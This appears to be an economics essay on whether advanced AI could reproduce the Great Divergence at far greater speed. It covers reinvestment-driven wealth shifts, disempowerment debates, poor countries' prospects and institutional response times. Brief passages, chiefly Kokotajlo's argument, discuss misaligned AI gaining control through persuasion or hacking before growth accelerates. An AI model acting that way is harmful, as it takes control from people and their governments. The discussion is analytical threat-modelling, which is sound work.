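After 12 years the second group is about nine times as rich as it was at the start, and the first is 86 times as rich. For nearly six years the second group also spends more than the first, so its members might not notice that they are losing anything.

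With the same reinvestment rates, the loss is much slower at ordinary returns.

| Return | First group's growth | Second group's growth | Time for the second group's share to fall from 33% to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 2% | 92 years |
| 20% | 18% | 8% | 25 years |
| 50% | 45% | 20% | 12 years |
| 100% | 90% | 40% | 7 years |

These returns are calculated after subtracting depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out and obsolete machines. Depreciation can be large. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, cite an estimate that graphics chips lose 30% of their value a year. At that rate, chips that earned 50% before depreciation would earn only 20% after it, and the loss would take 25 years instead of 12.

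### Ramsey's conjecture

Economists have studied this kind of divergence since 1928, when Frank Ramsey ended a paper on saving by conjecturing that a society whose members differ in patience would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level" (quoted in Mitra and Sorger, *On Ramsey's conjecture*, 2013).

A household's impatience is the return it needs before it will put off spending. Suppose one household needs 3% a year and another needs 5%. Both save while capital earns more than 5%. As capital accumulates, each extra machine adds less to output, so the return falls. Once it drops below 5%, the second household starts to spend its capital, but the first keeps saving until the return reaches 3%. At that return, the second household keeps spending its capital until it has only its wages.

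Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved part of the conjecture for households that cannot borrow. Such an economy has only one steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital. Becker's proof left open whether the economy would ever reach that state. Mitra and Sorger proved that it would, in finite time, if people adjust their saving continuously. Truman Bewley showed in 1982 that if households can borrow freely, all but the most patient eventually consume nothing.

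The result can fail if people make decisions at intervals, such as once a year. In one example that Mitra and Sorger cite, impatient households repeatedly run out of capital and rebuild it. In another, even the most patient household does. The proofs also assume that households live forever and foresee all future prices. If owners die and their heirs are no thriftier than anyone else, no family stays the most patient for long. Heirs who squander fortunes have limited inequality in the past, but would make little difference to a shift that takes 12 years.

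The two-group example differs from Ramsey's setting because the return stays at 50% however much capital people accumulate. The economist Takashi Hayashi explains that at a constant return, households divide into those whose wealth shrinks towards nothing and those whose wealth grows without limit. A return of 50% exceeds almost anyone's rate of impatience, so both groups would grow richer. The thrifty would still end up with nearly all the wealth, but the others wouldn't live at subsistence level.

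Ramsey's theory also gives a reason to doubt that anyone would reinvest only 40% of such a high income. In one standard model of saving, people spend a fraction of their wealth each year equal to their rate of impatience, whatever return they earn. The second group spends 30% of its wealth a year, which would imply a 30% rate of impatience, but Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, puts the return that savers normally require at only 3–5%. If two groups spent 3% and 5% of their wealth a year and earned 50%, they would reinvest 94% and 90% of their income. The loss would then take about 160 years, longer than China's did.

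The 12-year result therefore requires the second group to increase its spending by 20% every year. If it kept spending at the initial level, its share would fall to about 21% after seven years and then start to recover. Individuals might find it hard to raise their spending so fast for so long, but a government that has promised its citizens a fixed part of all AI income could do it easily, as could a firm whose shareholders insist on high dividends.

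### When capital earns nearly all the income

Trammell and his co-author, Dwarkesh Patel, apply this reasoning to a fully automated economy. Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality keeps growing because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose, which held inequality back. Full automation would remove this limit on inequality, and capital's share of income, historically 20–40% in rich countries, would approach 100%.

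Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone had the same saving rate, return and tax rate. The coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

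An essay by No Set Gauge, summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, similarly argues that if everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, everyone earns the same return and today's fortunes all grow at the same rate. By the reinvestment rule, though, equal returns keep the distribution of wealth fixed only if people also reinvest equally. Trammell and Patel expect that they won't, so persistent savers would grow steadily richer relative to everyone else.

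They also expect returns to differ. Large investors can buy into private firms while those firms are growing fastest, and most people can't. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. But differences in returns have a smaller effect than the difference in saving in the example. If two groups both reinvested 80% of their income but one earned a 50% return and the other 40%, the lower-earning group's share would take 38 years to fall from 33% to 5%.

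Albrecht objects that Trammell and Patel go straight to an extreme case. Capital can outgrow wages forever only if its return stays above what savers require, no matter how much capital accumulates. A shortage of land or energy could push the return below that level, and rapid progress also lowers it by making machines obsolete sooner. Capital might instead end up with 60% or 70% of income. A heavy tax on capital would then hurt workers by leaving them with fewer machines to work with.

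A falling return would also limit the loss of share. If the return in the two-group example started at 50% and halved every five years, the second group's share would level off at about 9% and never fall to 5%.

### What owners can do that China and India could not

The historical comparison is weaker for owners than for countries, because owners have more ways to respond.

| | China and India, 1820–1950 | Owners of AI systems |
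|---|---|---|
| Main source of the gap | Late and limited use of new technology | Different reinvestment rates |
| Access to the leader's technology | Poor | Equal, by assumption |
| Owning part of the leader's economy | Hardly possible for ordinary households | Possible through diversified funds, except in many private firms |
| What it takes to close the gap | New industries, skills and institutions | Less spending |
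| Redistribution | No authority above both sides | Taxes within a country, but weak coordination between countries |

An ordinary Indian household in 1850 had no practical way to buy shares in a British railway and usually had little to invest. An owner today can buy a fund that holds shares in thousands of companies. An owner can also change how much they spend far more easily than a country can build an industry.

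Even with 50% returns, these options help only people who own something. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Others own mainly a house, which Trammell and Patel think would gain little from automation.

Governments could use taxes to stop the shift in shares. If the first group in the example kept reinvesting 90% of its after-tax income, a 56% tax on its returns would slow its growth to 20%, the same as the second group's, as long as the government spent the revenue. Trammell and Patel propose a global tax on capital that rises with wealth, but they worry that owners would move their investments to countries that didn't join. High returns make this easier. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. They calculate that this country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as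 the other after around a decade at a 5% return, but after only one year at a 50% return.

They also propose a minimum spending rate, which would prevent big savers from outgrowing everyone else. Davidson suggests something closer to the opposite in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. The state would give everyone some capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the interest each year. This would give people a lasting income without yearly payments from the government, but it wouldn't protect their share, because someone who spends all the interest has a reinvestment rate of zero. If the second group did this while the first grew at 45%, its share would fall from 33% to 5% in six years. To prevent this, the law would also have to make people save part of the interest.

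### Output produced at home and income owned abroad

A country's output, or gross domestic product, is what people and machines produce inside its borders, whoever owns them. Its national income is what its residents earn, including profits from abroad and excluding profits that foreigners earn in the country. When people own capital in other countries, the two can change by different amounts, so a country can lose most of its share of output but less of its share of income.

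Suppose all income goes to capital, and a country's residents own everything at home plus a tenth of the capital in the rest of the world. If the country's share of world output falls from 33% to 5%, its share of world income falls from about 40% to 14.5%, which is the 5% produced at home plus a tenth of the other 95%. To keep that tenth, the residents have to reinvest their foreign earnings at the same rate as the other owners there.

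Foreign shares would have protected a country much less in the past, when most income went to workers. If capital received only 30% of income abroad, the same residents would end up with about 8% of world income instead of 14.5%.

Foreign ownership can also make a country's income smaller than its output. Trammell and Patel note that foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources. In Davidson's example, much of the profit from the German factories would go to American companies. Income from abroad also depends on whether another government lets it leave. A leading country that wanted to increase its own share could tax foreign shareholders heavily or seize their holdings, and a country with 5% of world output could do little about it.

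### Whether ownership protects people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system trying to take over. They think these institutions serve human interests largely because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Workers have received about 60% of American output for over a century. If machines replaced them, people might still grow richer through capital they own or government payments, but they would have less and less influence over what the economy produces.

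In notes he describes as very rough, Davidson agrees that wages would disappear but not that humans in general would lose control. If AI systems own nothing, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems did earn wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, since firms can always build more computers. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. Davidson expects economic power to become highly concentrated in a small fraction of humanity. He thinks AI would probably have to be misaligned, pursuing goals its owners didn't want, for even that group to lose control.

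Kulveit replied in the comments that it is hard to own a slice of everything when the economy is changing quickly. He cited the blogger Beren's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), which compares humans to the landed aristocracy. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, yet they lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years. Much of the growth was in factories and railways, which newcomers often built up from small beginnings by reinvesting profits.

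Beren argues that incumbents inevitably lose their share if even 1% of new value leaks to newcomers, but how fast they lose it depends heavily on the size of the leak. Suppose all owners earn 50% a year and reinvest everything, but part of the gain on the incumbents' capital goes to newcomers. With a 1% leak, the incumbents' share takes about two centuries to halve. With a 50% leak, it halves in less than four years and falls to 5% in about 16. Beren thinks incumbents in past economic revolutions probably kept less than half of the new value, but he gives no measurements.

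The newcomers needn't be AI systems, either. One commenter pointed out that most Americans and Canadians could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another answered that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people. Davidson concluded that the rules would concentrate wealth among the humans allowed to invest, which fits his view better than Kulveit's.

Whether AI systems could own property is therefore central to the dispute. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi argues that if they could, they would earn the best returns and end up with all the capital. He also argues that without the ability to own property, they would find it hard to do business. Beren sees little commercial reason to create AI systems independent of any owner, though he thinks they could emerge by mistake or as firms gradually gave their systems more autonomy.

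Kulveit's other main argument is that property rights and taxes both rely on the state. Davidson asked why this reliance would matter more than it does today. A commenter answered that people who lose their savings now can still work, whereas people who live entirely on capital could starve if they lost it. Kulveit and colleagues add that governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government funded by taxes from AI companies might behave the same way, and its citizens would depend on it for their income.

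Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people could keep some political power even without economic power, because they could still cause great destruction, for example with engineered viruses. Kulveit replies, with Zvi's endorsement, that such weapons threaten people more than they threaten a state run by machines. They would also give the state a reason to treat its own population as a danger.

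Kulveit also doubts that legal ownership means control. British customs officers still collect revenue in the King's name, but the King no longer decides how to spend it. AI that obeys a company or a ministry might likewise serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose power gradually and peacefully. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later British kings gave way knowing what could happen if they refused.

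Davidson has the stronger argument about the largest owners, as long as AI systems obey them. These owners could see that they were losing control, and they would be few enough to act together. His argument is much weaker for everyone else. Among American households, the richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares and the poorest half own 1%. Most people would have to rely on taxation and redistribution by a government that no longer needed their work.

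## Whether those who lose share still gain in absolute terms

The owners who spent most of their income lost nearly all their share of wealth but still became about nine times as rich. People in China and India gained almost nothing while their countries' shares fell.

### Incomes during the historical decline

Maddison's estimates of average income, in dollars at 1990 prices, show near-stagnation in both countries.

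| | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 600 | 530 | 552 | 439 |
| India | 533 | 533 | 673 | 619 |

Over these 130 years, average income fell by about a quarter in China and rose by about a sixth in India. The world average more than tripled. The Chinese figure for 1950 reflects years of invasion and civil war. Maddison put China's average income at $579 in 1933, close to its 1820 level, so the longer trend looks flat. India's total output doubled, but its population grew by more than 70%, which absorbed most of the increase.

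Economic historians disagree more about the period before 1820. Broadberry and Zhai find that Chinese income per person fell between the 1690s and the 1840s, because productivity declined and farmland didn't keep up with population. Debin Ma, in an interview for On Humans' *The Eastern Path to Modernity*, describes it as flat.

India's case is similarly disputed. Maddison's figures for Indian income per person barely change between 1700 and 1820. In *India and the great divergence*, Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta estimate that it fell steadily during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and then stabilised. They put it at over 60% of the British level in 1600 and less than 15% in 1871. An Ideas for India column attributes India's poverty at independence mainly to low investment in farming, since modern industries grew fairly fast under colonial rule.

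The figures also depend on which year's prices historians use to compare countries. Bolt tested several ways of projecting incomes backwards and concluded that Maddison's 1990 prices still give the most plausible results.

On any of these estimates, living standards rose little or not at all in the economies that lost share after 1820. But if AI repeated the Great Divergence in a few years, losing share would not necessarily mean mass poverty.

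### What the share calculation leaves open

The rescaled time depends only on the ratio between two economies. A given fall in share can happen while the laggard grows, stagnates or shrinks. To find out which, we have to apply the laggard's own growth rate, h, to the time the loss takes:

laggard's final output / starting output = (1 + h)^time

Since the time is the logarithm of the relative growth factor divided by the compounding gap, this becomes:

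ln(final output / starting output) = ln(relative growth factor) × ln(1 + h) / compounding gap

How much a laggard gains in absolute terms therefore depends on its growth relative to the compounding gap. Between 1820 and 1950, India's growth was about half its gap, so its output doubled. China's growth was about a fiftieth of its gap, and its output rose by 5%.

Each row of the next table has the same loss of share, from 32.9% to 4.5%.

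| Laggard's annual growth | Leader's annual growth | Time | Change in laggard's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% (China, 1820–1950) | 1.85% | 130 years | up 5% |
| −5% | 50% | 5.1 years | down 23% |
| 0% | 50% | 5.8 years | none |
| 5% | 50% | 6.6 years | up 38% |
| 20% | 70% | 6.7 years | up 241% |

The laggards in the last two rows lose share at almost the same speed, but one ends up with 38% more output than it started with and the other with more than three times as much.

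A fast loss of share also leaves less time for population growth to absorb the gains. If the population grows at 1% a year, it rises by only about 7% in 6.6 years, so output growth of 5% a year raises average income by 29%.

Latham-Proença's model of delayed automation gives a less extreme example. In its central scenario, the developing countries' share falls from 21% to 5%, but adding up the model's growth rates shows that their output still rises more than fourfold over the 25 years.

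These gains depend on growth rates that few laggards have reached. Growth of 5% a year is fast for a poor country, and 20% exceeds the peak rates of the East Asian economies. A laggard could grow at 20% only if much of the new technology had already reached it. Latham-Proença's model also assumes that the boom in rich countries leaves growth elsewhere unchanged until automation arrives, though the boom could raise or lower that growth.

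### How a boom abroad could raise incomes

The most direct benefit is cheaper imports. Suppose a country spends 30% of its income on imports and their prices halve. It can then buy everything it bought before for 85% of its income, which is equivalent to a rise in income of about 18%. If the imports became free, the equivalent rise would be about 43%. People would gain more by buying extra imports, and entirely new products could be worth more still. Output at constant prices leaves out the gain from cheaper imports, so living standards can rise faster than measured output.

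In a post first published on the blog ChatGDP, Latham-Proença argues that growth in poor countries would still matter even if there were cheap electric cars and pills that cure every disease, because people would need income to buy them. A country with nothing to sell can't benefit much from low prices abroad.

Income from capital owned abroad, discussed earlier, is another source of gains, but residents of most poor countries have invested very little abroad.

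Demand for minerals, energy and land could help poorer countries more. An economy that builds huge numbers of robots and power stations needs copper and land to put them on, and the owners of these resources could charge higher prices. But AI might help firms use fewer resources or find substitutes.

### When a poor country's output falls

A boom in rich countries can also reduce output in poor ones. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) models a rich and a poor region that make the same product. Both use workers, ordinary capital and "robots", meaning any machine or software that can replace workers. The regions differ only in overall productivity. Output per person is 15 times as high in the rich region as in the poor one, which is the ratio between the United States and low-income countries. Capital can move between the regions, but workers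 can't.

Firms use more robots where labour is expensive. In the model:

ratio of robots per worker = (ratio of wages)^elasticity

If wages are ten times as high in the rich region as in the poor one, the rich region has ten times as many robots per worker when the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers is 1, and a thousand times as many when it is 3. At the higher elasticity, robots are a tiny part of the poor region's economy, so it gains little when they improve.

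Alonso and colleagues then double the productivity of robots in both regions. At an elasticity of 1, output grows by the same percentage in each. At an elasticity of 3, output per person in the rich region eventually rises by about 39%. In the poor region, it falls at first and eventually rises by less than in the rich region.

The initial fall occurs because savers in the poor region lend their money to the rich one, where robots and the ordinary capital used alongside them earn more. The poor region's ordinary capital shrinks for a long time, and output and wages fall with it. Wages also fall in the rich region, but by less, and they recover sooner.

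In the long run, the capital outflow lets people in the poor region consume more than they produce, because they earn interest on what they lent. If their government had stopped capital from leaving, the economy would have avoided most of the disruption, but people would have lost almost all of the long-run rise in consumption. The model assumes that a single household receives both the wages and the interest. In practice, whether workers share in the rise depends on who owns the foreign assets.

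The permanent loss from falling export prices appears in a version of the model with two products, where robots replace only unskilled workers. They make up 98% of the poor region's workforce and 70% of the rich region's, so the poor region specialises in the product that needs more unskilled work. If robots replace unskilled workers easily enough, the fall in that product's price outweighs the benefit of better robots, and the poor region ends up producing less than before. The rich region makes more of the same product.

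If robots replaced skilled workers instead, prices would move in the poor region's favour. If AI automates cognitive work first, its early effects could therefore help countries that export the products of manual labour. Capable physical robots would then remove that advantage. Countries that export office work are exposed sooner, and UNDP warns of job losses in areas such as call centres.

The model shows how an absolute loss could happen, but the change it simulates is small. Even if the poor region gained nothing, a 39% rise in the rich region's output would account for only about a seventh of the logarithm of China's relative growth factor. The model also leaves out two possible effects. Poor countries might raise their output by copying technology, and automation might take away the skills they learn by manufacturing for export.

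Some evidence suggests that richer countries benefit more from robots. *Diffusion of Industrial Robots and Inclusive Growth* compared 74 economies between 2004 and 2016. Greater use of industrial robots was associated with higher productivity and employment in developed economies, but had no significant link with either in developing ones. Workers' share of income was lower where robots spread in developing economies, but not in developed ones. Alonso and colleagues' model instead predicts a larger fall in the rich region. These are correlations from a period before AI could do much general work, so they give the model only weak support.

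### Countries that sell labour or resources

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, ask when a technology that makes the world richer would make a whole country poorer. In one of their models, a developing country owns no capital and sells goods made by unskilled workers. World output is:

output = capital^α × labour^(1 − α)

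Capital here includes the skills of trained workers. Unskilled workers everywhere receive a fraction 1 − α of output, and the country's income is its part of that total. Automation raises α, so firms rely more on capital. Output grows because capital is plentiful, but the workers' fraction shrinks. Their income falls if the decline in their fraction outweighs the growth in output.

For example, suppose automation raises α from 0.4 to 0.5, which cuts the workers' fraction from 60% to 50%.

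| Capital per worker, as a multiple of the level at which the new technology starts to pay | Change in world output | Change in the labour exporter's income |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | up 12% | down 7% |
| 10 | up 26% | up 5% |

The country therefore loses when automation is only moderately better than the old method, and gains when it is much better. If AI raised output as much as the explosive-growth models predict, this short-run loss would be less likely, unless machines took over nearly all of labour's role in production.

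Over time, higher returns lead owners to build up more capital, which raises wages. If labour is the only input that nobody can accumulate and savers require the same return as before, workers must eventually be better off. That result can fail if land or natural resources are also scarce, because their owners may capture the whole gain and more. In the extreme case where machines and workers are perfect substitutes, all long-run gains from higher productivity go to the owners of natural resources.

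This would help countries that own scarce resources. But Korinek and Stiglitz also model technologies that replace natural resources with skilled labour. A resource exporter then loses in absolute terms unless its resources are extremely scarce. They expect oil exporters to fare very differently from exporters of rare earth metals.

The worst case described is a crowded country that exports manufactured goods and imports food. If machines elsewhere make the same goods more cheaply, wages could fall below what workers need to live. The world as a whole would be richer, so the winners could afford to compensate the losers, but no institution exists to make such transfers between countries.

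A country could also keep its present income but lose its best route to a higher one. Korinek and Stiglitz share Andersen's worry that automation will stop countries from catching up through low-wage exports alone. They suggest that AI could instead raise productivity in farming and services, and that China may be among the winners because its economy no longer depends mainly on cheap labour.

Two International Monetary Fund studies suggest that poor countries will have trouble keeping up. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) finds that AI would probably boost growth more in rich countries even if poor ones were better prepared and had better access to it. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) recommends making AI easier to learn and use in countries with weak skills, because access alone isn't enough. Neither result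 implies that poor countries would become poorer, since a smaller boost to growth is still a gain.

A country is most likely to lose in absolute terms if it sells mainly unskilled labour and owns little capital and little scarce land. A country that owns capital or scarce land, or can use the new machines itself, has a good chance of growing richer while its share of output falls.

### Goods that depend on rank

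If prices stay the same, a person whose income triples can buy three times as much food or medicine, however rich other people become. That isn't true of what economists call positional goods, such as the military security discussed at the start, because their supply is fixed or one party can succeed only if another fails.

Suppose the laggard grows at 20% and the leader at 70% until the laggard's share falls from 32.9% to 4.5%. Each side spends a fixed fraction of its income on each good in the table.

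| Good | Laggard at the start | Laggard after 6.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| Food, at an unchanged price | 100 meals | 341 meals |
| Land, which goes to the highest bidders | 33 of 100 plots | between 4 and 5 plots |
| Influence over a vote, in proportion to lobbying | 33% | 4.5% |
| Military spending, relative to the leader's | 49% | 4.7% |

The laggard can afford far more food, but the price of a plot rises about 25-fold because the two sides' combined income rises by that much. The last three results would be the same if the laggard hadn't grown at all and the leader had grown about tenfold, so absolute growth can't make up for a lower rank in these cases.

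The laggard would have to spend 10.4 times as large a fraction of its output to keep its old position, if the leader's fraction stayed the same. If both had spent 2% of output on their armed forces, the laggard would now need to spend about 21%. It could afford this more easily than before, because the remaining 79% of its output would be well over twice its total output at the start. But the leader could undo the effect by raising its own spending slightly.

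None of these goods depends entirely on rank. People who already own land don't have to bid for it, and they gain when its price rises. A country can also ban foreigners from buying its land or funding its political campaigns. A small military force can deter a much larger one if it can do enough damage, although the leader's better technology might make that harder.

The weak state finances that Maddison counted among China's military problems were partly a choice. On Humans reports that the Qing dynasty had eliminated most external threats by the late 1700s and kept taxes low to preserve stability. When a British embassy arrived in 1793, the government had more than two years of tax revenue in reserve, and the emperor was confident he needed nothing from Europe.

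Ma estimates that by the first Opium War, Britain collected about 100 times as much silver per person as China did. Much of that difference came from higher British wages. Measured in working time, the British tax burden was roughly nine times as heavy, since a British worker needed 17 to 20 days to earn a year's taxes and a Chinese peasant needed about two. China's reserves were large by its own standards, but they gave little protection against a state that could raise so much more.

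A loss of rank could also become permanent. On ChatGDP, Latham-Proença cites a 2021 argument by Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, that advanced AI could let whoever is in power stay there indefinitely. Latham-Proença also considers a future so rich that initial differences in income stop mattering. They could stop mattering for food and medicine, because everyone could have enough, but they would still matter in a contested vote or a war, because more output doesn't allow both sides to win.

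## Whether societies would have time to respond

A country that sees its share of output falling can train workers, build power stations, change its laws or make a treaty with the leader, but all of these take time. China's historical loss took about six generations. At growth gaps of 20 to 100 percentage points, a similar loss would take three to thirteen years, or roughly one to three terms of government.

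China and India had six generations to respond, but neither kept its share of world output from falling. India was under British rule for most of the period, so it had no government of its own to respond. China had its own government, but that government reformed slowly. China lost its first war with Britain in 1842 but kept selecting officials by examinations in classical texts until 1905.

Japan moved much faster. A new government took power in 1868, copied Western industry and armies, and defeated China 27 years later. If those 27 years shrank in the same proportion as the time over which China's share of output fell, Japan would have had about 32 months at a 20-point gap and about eight months at a 100-point gap.

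### How long institutions take

The table gives examples of how long common responses have taken. The last column shows the share of output a laggard would have left by the end of each response if it started with China's 32.9% and did not grow while everyone else grew at 50% a year.

| Process | Time taken | Laggard's share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate of a quarter's output by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, counted from the start of the quarter | 4 months | 30% |
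| The European Union's AI Act, from proposal (2021) to entry into force (2024) | 3.3 years | 11% |
| The World Bank's comparison of national outputs at common prices for 2021, published in May 2024 | 3.4 years | 11% |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, from the opening of talks (1973) to signature (1982) | 9 years | 1.3% |
| The American nuclear reactor Vogtle 3, from first concrete (2013) to commercial operation (2023) | 10.4 years | 0.7% |
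| Schooling from age 6 to 18 | 12 years | 0.4% |

These are single cases, and some are slow for their kind. Solar farms and gas-fired plants can be built much faster than reactors, though in Binder's model even a fully automated economy needs more than four years to double its power supply. The processes in the last three rows take longer than China's entire rescaled loss, so a country that started one only when the gap opened would finish after the loss had already happened.

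Measurement is the fastest process in the table, but the early figures are the least reliable. Statisticians revise them for years as better data arrive, and comparing countries requires price surveys that take even longer. Between surveys, the World Bank extrapolates from each country's growth figures. Extrapolation works well when prices change slowly, but it would be much harder if machines halved in price every year.

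### A century of change in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine that all the events of 1925 to 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. The first Moon landing comes in mid-1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The first test of an atomic bomb comes 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. Thirty former colonies become independent states and write constitutions within a year.

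Faster change would be difficult to respond to because some things wouldn't speed up with it. If everything sped up equally, people included, history would follow the same course and nobody would notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest a second version of the thought experiment, in which technology changes at its historical pace but people are awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. They would have to understand the same inventions and make the same decisions with a tenth of the time to think.

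A 20-point growth gap also compresses the timeline almost exactly tenfold, shortening China's loss of output share from 130 years to 12.8. A 100-point gap compresses it nearly fortyfold, and a waking day shortened by the same factor would last about 26 minutes.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is their clearest example of how having less time could make decisions riskier. The crisis lasted 13 days. If events had moved ten times as fast, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to choose his response to the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

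The exercise probably exaggerates the burden on governments, because most inventions need no decision from a head of state. Officials could also ignore minor matters and concentrate on a few large ones, as they do in wartime. But the exercise also shows a problem that growth figures don't measure. Countries usually learn how to regulate a technology by making mistakes and correcting them, which doesn't work if a correction takes ten years and the technology is obsolete after two.

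Whether technology will advance this fast is a separate question. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI's total research effort is growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. If those trends lasted until AI contributed as much as human researchers, total research effort would then grow far faster than it does now. They expect slower progress where experiments are expensive or take a long time, as in drug development. The weak links that Jones describes could slow progress further, giving institutions more time than the exercise suggests.

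### Whether AI could speed up institutions as well

Governments would have AI too, and could use it to draft laws, predict the effects of a policy and process applications in minutes. It could also help negotiate treaties, where each side usually hides what it would accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two governments could give their secrets to AI negotiators, which would work out a deal, report only its terms and delete everything else.

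They still expect human decisions to be a bottleneck. Politicians may distrust good advice or prefer loyal advisers. Training takes time, and so does replacing the people in charge, since political terms last for years. When they wrote in March 2025, British and American civil servants doing sensitive work couldn't easily use the best publicly available models.

Access has improved since then. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic began offering their models to American federal agencies for a dollar. But the effects measured so far are small. In June 2025 the British government reported on a trial in which 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. They estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day, about 6% of their working time. A smaller evaluation by Britain's Department for Business and Trade, published later that year, also found time savings but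 no good evidence that they made the department more productive.

Both British trials took place in late 2024 with software that mainly drafted and summarised text, so newer systems could save far more time. But drafting is only part of what governments do. Suppose a law takes three years, one for research and drafting and two for consultation, bargaining and votes. If AI did the research and drafting in a day, the law would still take two years. To keep up with change that happens ten times as fast, the whole process would have to take less than four months.

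Legislators can move that fast when they want to. In March 1933, the US Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act on the day President Roosevelt proposed it. This is easiest when one legislature can act alone, using existing officials and banks. But a country losing its share of output to a foreign economy may need its rival's agreement, or skills and power stations it doesn't have.

Governments could make some decisions in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing on a trigger, such as the point at which AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers, so that governments don't spend the critical months arguing about whether anything unusual is happening. They also suggest that the United States and China agree now to share the benefits of advanced AI, whoever develops it first. Most governments would prefer a guaranteed 20% of a vastly larger economy to a 20% chance of all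 of it. Either country would have much less reason to sign after developing advanced AI first.

They also suggest that a power with a comfortable lead could slow down during the most dangerous period without falling behind. This would give everyone more time, including the countries that were behind. But a large lead also causes those countries' loss of share, so they would be relying on the leader to use its lead for their benefit.

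### Output share as a warning sign

A country that waited for its share of world output to fall might respond too late, even if its institutions acted quickly. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people could lose most of their ability to influence how AI develops before growth in world output speeds up at all.

He starts by noting that faster growth and loss of control would both be effects of more capable AI. Output accelerates only after firms have deployed the new systems widely. Control could be lost through different abilities, such as persuasion or hacking, and after a different delay, so the two need not happen together. A system that had to neutralise only a few opponents might not need to change the economy first.

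New technologies can reduce output at first. Economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt describe research suggesting that the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer all required costly reorganisation before they brought gains. Growth figures could therefore look ordinary, or even disappointing, during the years when a response would do the most good.

Kokotajlo's example is European expansion. He thinks that by 1700 other societies could already do little to prevent European dominance. European powers then ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and held forts and ports along the coasts of Africa and Asia. Yet world output still seemed to be on the path it had followed since antiquity, and growth didn't clearly pick up until about 1850.

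The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that growth in the leading countries had sped up well before then. He used figures from the Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work. Population is a rough guide to output in this period because average incomes changed slowly.

| Period | Population growth per year, United Kingdom | Population growth per year, world |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.09% |
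| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.41% |

Even growth of 0.14% a year was fast for its time. If that rate had lasted for the 6,000 years before 1000, it would have multiplied the population about 4,000-fold, whereas common estimates are closer to 50-fold. On this reading, a careful observer would have had some warning, and the equivalent today would be an American economy that doubled in 15 years and then again in seven, with the most dramatic changes coming during the second doubling.

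Kokotajlo accepted that output in the most advanced countries is a better guide than world output, and that the European case supports his view less than he had thought. He still thinks control could be lost before growth speeds up. Christiano still expects growth to speed up first, partly because firms could develop and deploy AI products far faster than earlier technologies.

Even if Christiano is right about growth rates, anyone watching only shares of world output would have had little warning of the Great Divergence. In 1700, Britain's share was 2.9%, too small to alarm them, and China's was still rising.

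A laggard would therefore do better to watch the leader's growth rate than its own share of output. Orders for chips, machine tools and power equipment would give even earlier warning, because factories have to be built before they add much to output. None of these measures would detect a loss of influence that didn't depend on new factories. To detect that, governments would have to test what AI systems can do, including systems that companies use internally and haven't released.

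### Nuclear weapons and the link between output and power

Losing share of output might also matter less for security than it did in the nineteenth century. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued against Davidson that nuclear weapons prevent a country from gaining a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone.

Before nuclear weapons, a state's ability to resist coercion depended heavily on the size of its economy, because it needed armed forces that could match an attacker's. A state with a second-strike capability, the ability to strike back after a nuclear attack, only needs to be able to do unacceptable damage. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either.

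These ratios are comparable to those in the share calculation. When China's share reached 4.5%, the rest of the world's output was about 21 times its own. The United States' output alone exceeds Russia's by a ratio nearly as large, and North Korea's disadvantage is almost 50 times worse. Neither country has lost, so economic size alone does not settle such contests.

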